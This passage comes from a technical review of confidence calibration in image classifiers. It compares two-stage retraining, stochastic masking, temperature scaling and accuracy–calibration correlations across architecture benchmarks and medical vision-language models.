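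The vision transformer results don't establish the claim either. The 1.5-point accuracy gain is probably real, and the test is fairer because the layers outside the calibrator started at the baseline's learning rate. But Jordahn and Olmos got 82.56% with the same architecture, nine points more than this test's baseline. Temperature scaling also matched the slow final layer's NLL of 0.76, and the versions with an added temperature or matrix had no clear gain in accuracy.

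The accuracy gain on CIFAR-100 seems to come from correcting an undertrained baseline. The calibration improvement is more reliable, but its margin over post-hoc methods is uncertain. Temperature scaling left the ResNet-101 with an ECE of 0.189 on CIFAR-100, another sign that the temperature was badly fitted.

The variational two-stage method's 52.71% needs similar caution. It is 12 points below the cross-entropy average, although the method had kept accuracy intact two years earlier, and Olmos is an author of both papers. With the Wide ResNet it reached 63.21%, six points below cross-entropy, but on CIFAR-10 it was a point above. Its accuracy also varied much less between seeds than the baseline's. That would fit five second stages built on a single first-stage network, as in the 2024 experiments. If so, an unlucky first stage could account for part of the drop in accuracy.

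### Stochastic masking on stronger baselines

In *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on networks that start near 78% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Their method, MaC-Cal, also freezes the features and trains a new classifier. During this training, it switches off a random share of the classifier's weights and does not update them.

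The share $q$ of weights that stay on begins at one half. After each epoch $t$, the method moves it by

$$q_t=q_{t-1}+\mathrm{clip}\bigl(\mathrm{Conf}_t-\gamma\,\mathrm{Acc}_t,\,-\eta_t,\,\eta_t\bigr)$$

where Conf and Acc are mean confidence and accuracy on the training images and $\eta_t$ is a shrinking limit on the step. The constant $\gamma$, below 1, stands in for the drop in accuracy from training images to new ones. The rule needs no held-out labels, but someone has to choose $\gamma$. Ni and colleagues report that ECE improved over a wide range of values.

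They also added the parts one at a time, apparently to a DenseNet-121:

| Step | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.61% | 0.037 | 78.03% | 0.160 |
| Retrain with random masks | 94.66% | 0.035 | 77.80% | 0.131 |
| Block updates to masked weights | 94.28% | 0.020 | 76.15% | 0.029 |
| Use a two-layer classifier | 95.23% | 0.020 | 77.95% | 0.022 |
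| Adjust the share, with shrinking steps | 95.26% | 0.010 | 77.88% | 0.017 |

Blocking the updates accounts for most of the calibration improvement on CIFAR-100 but lowers accuracy by 1.65 points. Adding a layer to the classifier recovers the accuracy and keeps the calibration improvement, which suggests that the classifier without it was too limited for 100 classes. The full method's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 0.15 points below that of cross-entropy, well within the noise. Its 0.65-point gain on CIFAR-10 is about two standard errors and comes from a single seed.

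Compared with the ResNet-101 result, this is better evidence that a change to the classifier can fix calibration without hurting a good network. It is less clear whether masking beats temperature scaling, because Ni and colleagues compared it only with other training methods. Averaged over four architectures, masking gave an ECE of 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and 0.023 on CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues, whose code and training schedule Ni and colleagues used, got 0.012 and 0.038 from temperature-scaled cross-entropy on nearly the same four networks. On this rough comparison, masking is slightly better on CIFAR-100 and about level on CIFAR-10.

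In the same experiments, two-stage training of stronger networks lowered average ECE on CIFAR-100 only from 0.150 to 0.124, while the variational version lowered it to 0.081. On CIFAR-10, plain two-stage training made all four networks slightly worse calibrated. Stronger networks may have less miscalibration to correct, but the second stage also differed between studies. Ni and colleagues ran it for 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, while Jordahn and Olmos used 0.0001 and typically kept a classifier from the first epoch or two. If early stopping accounts for much of the improvement in calibration, the longer schedule would undo it.

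Masking combines well with mixup. Blended images train the features and ordinary images train the new classifier, so accuracy on CIFAR-100 stays close to that of mixup alone (80.75% against 80.82%), while average ECE falls from 0.049 to 0.033. The second stage adds only about 5% to training time. Combining masking with dual focal loss on Tiny ImageNet, however, cut accuracy from 54.65% to 2.76%, with an ECE of 0.008, unless the accuracy figure is a misprint.

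## Accuracy and calibration compared across thousands of architectures

When no calibration method is applied, more accurate networks are sometimes better calibrated and sometimes worse. This relationship between accuracy and calibration has changed with each generation of networks.

In 2017 Guo and colleagues varied the size of a ResNet on CIFAR-100. In one series they added layers while keeping 64 filters in every convolutional layer. In another they widened the network by adding filters while keeping 14 layers. Test error fell in both series, but ECE grew substantially. They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network so that it trains more easily, slightly raised a six-layer network's accuracy but worsened its calibration. They did not go so far as to claim that size causes miscalibration.

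### Newer designs reversed the pattern twice

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The newest families, notably the non-convolutional vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, were both accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, so the size effect reported in 2017 was still present but weaker. Changing the number of bins used to compute ECE could also reverse the sign of the correlation between accuracy and ECE, so a weak correlation between them deserves little trust.

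By 2025 the newest networks were again more accurate but worse calibrated, this time because they were underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* compares three older ImageNet networks (ResNet, a vision transformer and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the vision transformer's to 0.021, so ConvNeXt was then both more accurate and better calibrated. On ImageNet-v2, a newer test set, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 even without scaling, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

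The ranking also depended on the type of image. On four medical datasets, the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers, regardless of generation.

These differences are hard to attribute to architecture alone because the networks were also trained differently. For example, unlike the ResNet, ConvNeXt was pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet.

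### One skeleton, 39,234 architectures

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) removed most of these differences in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*. The team includes all three inventors of dual focal loss. They measured the calibration of networks from NATS-Bench, a public collection built for research on architecture search, the automated search for good network designs. All the networks share one skeleton of repeated blocks, called cells.

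In one part of the collection, the wiring of the cell varies. Each of a cell's six connections can be a small convolution, a larger convolution, an average over neighbouring pixels, a plain copy or nothing. That gives $5^6=15{,}625$ cells, of which 6,466 are really different. In the other part, the wiring is fixed and each of five layers has one of eight widths, from 8 to 64 filters, which gives $8^5=32{,}768$ designs.

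Each of the 39,234 architectures comes trained separately on three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small ImageNet with 120 classes and 16-by-16-pixel images. Tao and colleagues therefore evaluated 117,702 networks, though they call these unique architectures.

Higher accuracy went with lower ECE among wiring designs that exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but not across all designs. The correlation was strong in the 1,000 most accurate networks and had disappeared when the sample grew to 4,000. Tao and colleagues conclude that these results challenge the trade-off between accuracy and calibration hinted at in earlier work on focal loss and soft calibration penalties.

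Much of the pattern above 90% accuracy may follow from how ECE is calculated. If these networks all have a mean confidence of about 98% and are overconfident at every confidence level, ECE is roughly 0.98 minus accuracy, or 0.07 for a network with 91% accuracy and 0.04 for one with 94%. The second network has a lower ECE because its accuracy is closer to the shared mean confidence. Its confidence scores may be no better at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones.

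The full sample also contains very poor networks. If all six connections of a cell are "nothing", no information about the image gets through, and the network can only learn how common each class is. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy and confidence should both be about 10%, with an ECE near zero. With these networks included, low accuracy is no longer associated with high ECE.

The effect of width depended on the dataset. On the small ImageNet, ECE rose from about 0.03 to 0.08 as the layers grew from 8 to 64 filters. On CIFAR-10, width had a modest effect, and when networks were compared by total size, calibration got worse and then improved as they grew. So the 2017 finding held on the small ImageNet, the harder dataset, but mostly not on CIFAR-10.

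### The calibration generalisation gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, offer an account that fits both results. They start from an inequality that always holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}}\le\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}+\bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

The last term is the calibration generalisation gap. They then make two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy. One is that ECE on the training images is close to zero, even while the network still gets many of them wrong. The other is that the calibration gap is no larger than the gap in error:

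$$\bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|\le\bigl|\mathrm{Error}_{\text{test}}-\mathrm{Error}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

Together they imply that a network with 99% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy should have a test ECE of at most about 0.19.

Carrell and colleagues write that neither claim is true universally, but the bound should usually hold. If a network is calibrated on its training images, its mean confidence on them equals its training accuracy. If its mean confidence is no higher on test images, and it is overconfident on them at every confidence level, then its test ECE equals its mean test confidence minus its test accuracy. That difference cannot exceed training accuracy minus test accuracy.

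The experiments used CIFAR-5m, a set of over five million artificial images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. That was enough images to compare networks trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs with networks that saw fresh images in every epoch and so could not memorise them. The main task was to tell cars from trucks.

A small vision transformer trained on the fixed set had a test ECE below 0.05 early in training, when its test error was still above 20%. Test error then kept falling while test ECE rose, and the two were close by the end. Training ECE fell to zero. When the model was trained on fresh images instead, test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. This bound held throughout training for several types of network, both convolutional and non-convolutional, and the ten-class version of the experiment showed the same pattern.

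The bound can also be checked against networks from the earlier sections. Mukhoti and colleagues' cross-entropy networks had an average error of 22.8% and an ECE of 0.182 on CIFAR-100, and 4.7% and 0.041 on CIFAR-10. If they fitted their training images almost perfectly, the bound limits their ECE to about 0.228 and 0.047, and both measured values are below these limits, though not by much. Singh and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet reached about 78% accuracy in training and 75.8% in testing, but its ECE of 0.034 was larger than this gap of roughly two points. Either the network was not fully calibrated on its training images or the bound failed slightly.

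The account predicts that anything that narrows the error gap will tend to improve calibration, including more data, stronger augmentation and smaller networks. It also suggests that a larger network should be worse calibrated when it widens the gap. Suppose a larger design raises training accuracy from 60% to 99% and test accuracy from 55% to 70%. The gap grows from 5 points to 29, which allows a far higher ECE. This is probably what happened to the ResNets on CIFAR-100 and to the wide networks on the small ImageNet. Once training accuracy is near 100%, the gap is just the test error, so every further gain in test accuracy lowers the upper limit on ECE. This is consistent with the results for networks above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

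The error gap is only an upper bound on ECE, and temperature scaling can bring ECE far below it without narrowing the gap. The claim about training images also applies only to networks trained with cross-entropy, since focal loss can leave a network underconfident on those images. Good calibration on training data doesn't guarantee good calibration on test data. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that with Muon, a recent optimiser, training ECE fell to near zero while test ECE stayed high.

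### Rankings that don't carry over

Tao and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to test whether architectures with a low ECE on one benchmark are also well calibrated elsewhere. The correlation is the share of architecture pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other.

The networks' ECE rankings on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with their rankings on CIFAR-100 and none with those on the small ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and the small ImageNet was negative. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and the small ImageNet agreed somewhat better. For eleven vision transformers, the rankings on ImageNet also agreed little with those on either CIFAR dataset.

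Noise probably explains some of this. Each ranking uses only one trained network per architecture and dataset, and the best designs differ so little in ECE that chance can reorder many of them. But noise pushes correlations towards zero, so it is a poor explanation for the negative correlation.

Temperature scaling also changes how networks rank by ECE. Across all the wiring designs on CIFAR-10, the correlation between ECE before and after scaling was almost zero. Wang and colleagues had reported that scaling changes the ranking of regularised networks, and this result extends their finding to ordinary ones. The correlation was negative for six hand-designed networks trained on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, focal loss or MMCE.

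This is probably because unscaled ECE mostly measures general overconfidence, which temperature scaling removes. The remaining error is small and depends heavily on the binning. The scaled ECE doubled with 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500, while the unscaled ECE changed much less. So anyone who plans to use temperature scaling has little reason to choose an architecture for its unscaled ECE.

### Searching for both at once

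Picking the design with the lowest ECE could produce a useless classifier, as the "nothing" cells show. Tao and colleagues therefore combined the two measures in a harmonic calibration score:

$$\mathrm{HCS}_\beta=(1+\beta)\,\frac{\mathrm{Acc}\,(1-\mathrm{ECE})}{\beta\,\mathrm{Acc}+(1-\mathrm{ECE})}$$

The score is a weighted harmonic mean of accuracy and $1-\mathrm{ECE}$, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to calibration. Three search programs optimised first for accuracy alone and then for the score at three values of $\beta$. Local search repeatedly makes small changes to a design and keeps those that improve it. Regularised evolution mutates the better designs in a changing population. Random search tries designs at random. Each table cell gives the accuracy and ECE of the design found.

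| Goal of the search | Local search | Regularised evolution | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 94.01%, 0.0425 | 93.91%, 0.0420 | 93.52%, 0.0415 |
| Score with β = 1 | 93.98%, 0.0409 | 93.94%, 0.0417 | 93.59%, 0.0421 |
| Score with β = 2 | 93.73%, 0.0405 | 93.80%, 0.0414 | 93.06%, 0.0412 |
| Score with β = 3 | 93.57%, 0.0391 | 93.62%, 0.0390 | 93.55%, 0.0423 |

With local search, going from optimizing accuracy alone to putting the heaviest weight on calibration lowered accuracy by 0.44 points and ECE by 0.0034, or about 1.3 points of accuracy for each 0.01 of ECE. Setting $\beta=1$ gave nearly half of that ECE reduction and lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, so most of the accuracy loss came from weighting calibration more heavily than that.

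This is a poor trade of accuracy for calibration, since temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks from 0.041 to 0.012 without changing their accuracy. The differences are also small enough for chance to matter. Tao and colleagues do not report how much results varied across repeated searches, and random search with $\beta=3$ ended with a higher ECE than random search for accuracy.

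### Why a correlation across networks doesn't predict what a method will do

The term "trade-off" is used for three separate questions, including whether accurate networks tend to be well calibrated and whether a method lowers a network's accuracy. The answers to these two can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Three networks each have a mean confidence of 98%, which a training penalty lowers to 94%. All three are overconfident both before and after the penalty.

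| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy with the penalty | ECE with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.08 | 89% | 0.05 |
| B | 92% | 0.06 | 91% | 0.03 |
| C | 94% | 0.04 | 93% | 0.01 |

Within each pair of columns, more accurate networks are better calibrated. Within each row, however, the penalty lowers ECE but also lowers accuracy by a point. Pooling all six results hides this loss too, because accuracy and ECE are still negatively correlated (−0.51).

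The pattern among accurate NATS-Bench networks reflects differences between designs, mostly in how well they generalise, so it can't refute a reported drop in accuracy from focal loss or a calibration penalty.

### Robots and medical images

Outside ordinary image classification, the relation between accuracy and ECE varies by model. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) covers 22 combinations of robot-control models and task sets. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to have lower ECE where they failed less often, while UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend. NLL and the Brier score rose with task error for all four models, as expected, because both scores reflect refinement as well as calibration.

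*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, evaluated vision-language models on medical images. These models classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. The test covered eight pretrained networks in 1,638 runs on photographs of the retina, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Most runs kept the network frozen and tuned only the text prompt, using 16 training images per class.

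For each method and network, Sharifdeen and colleagues computed the correlation between accuracy and ECE across datasets. Temperature scaling, MDCA, margin-based label smoothing and prompt tuning with no calibration method often gave negative correlations, meaning that ECE tended to be lower on datasets where accuracy was higher. The correlations were consistently positive for ECCV_Penalty, a method from Balamurali Murugesan and others (2024) that penalises logits outside the range they had before tuning. Sharifdeen and colleagues conclude that there is "no universal accuracy-calibration trade-off".

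The mixed signs support that wording, but the individual correlations are weak evidence. The X-ray values are all close to 1 or −1 because there are only two X-ray datasets, and two points always lie on a straight line. Even with the four retina datasets, a correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Correlations across datasets also partly reflect how easy each dataset is, so they don't isolate the method's effect.

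Margin-based label smoothing may have had no effect. In the one setting with detailed results, it had the same average accuracy as plain prompt tuning, 69.18%, and nearly the same ECE, 0.0445 against 0.0444. Presumably the logit gaps rarely exceeded the margin, so its correlations are those of networks trained without it.

The comparison of prompt-tuning methods is more informative, because the network and data stay the same. These are averages over the four retina datasets:

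| Prompt-tuning method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| HiCroPL | 75.5% | 0.035 |
| PromptSRC | 72.0% | 0.115 |
| MaPLe | 69.3% | 0.054 |
| CoOp | 69.2% | 0.044 |
| KgCoOp | 68.1% | 0.048 |
| ProGrad | 66.3% | 0.231 |

In the results reported by Sharifdeen and colleagues, HiCroPL ranks first on both accuracy and calibration, and ProGrad ranks last on both. They nevertheless describe the results as a clear trade-off and name PromptSRC as the most accurate method.

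They also propose a training penalty, because many of the tuned networks were underconfident. For each image it takes the lead of the true class's logit over every other logit. With $\mu$ as the mean of these leads in a batch and $\sigma^2$ as their variance, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}-\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma^2$$

Raising $\mu$ makes the network more confident in the true class, and the variance term stops a few leads from growing very large. Across 12 combinations of network and image type, the penalty lowered ECE by an average of 0.008 and accuracy by an average of 0.12 points. Accuracy fell in nine combinations. ECE fell in ten but rose for both networks on tissue slides, where overconfidence was the more prominent problem.

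Raising $\alpha$ did produce a trade-off on the retina images. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.01, increasing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3 raised accuracy from 69.05% to 70.49% but also raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.068. At $\alpha=0.2$, however, accuracy was 70.15% and ECE was 0.042, both better than the 69.18% and 0.044 of the same network without the penalty.
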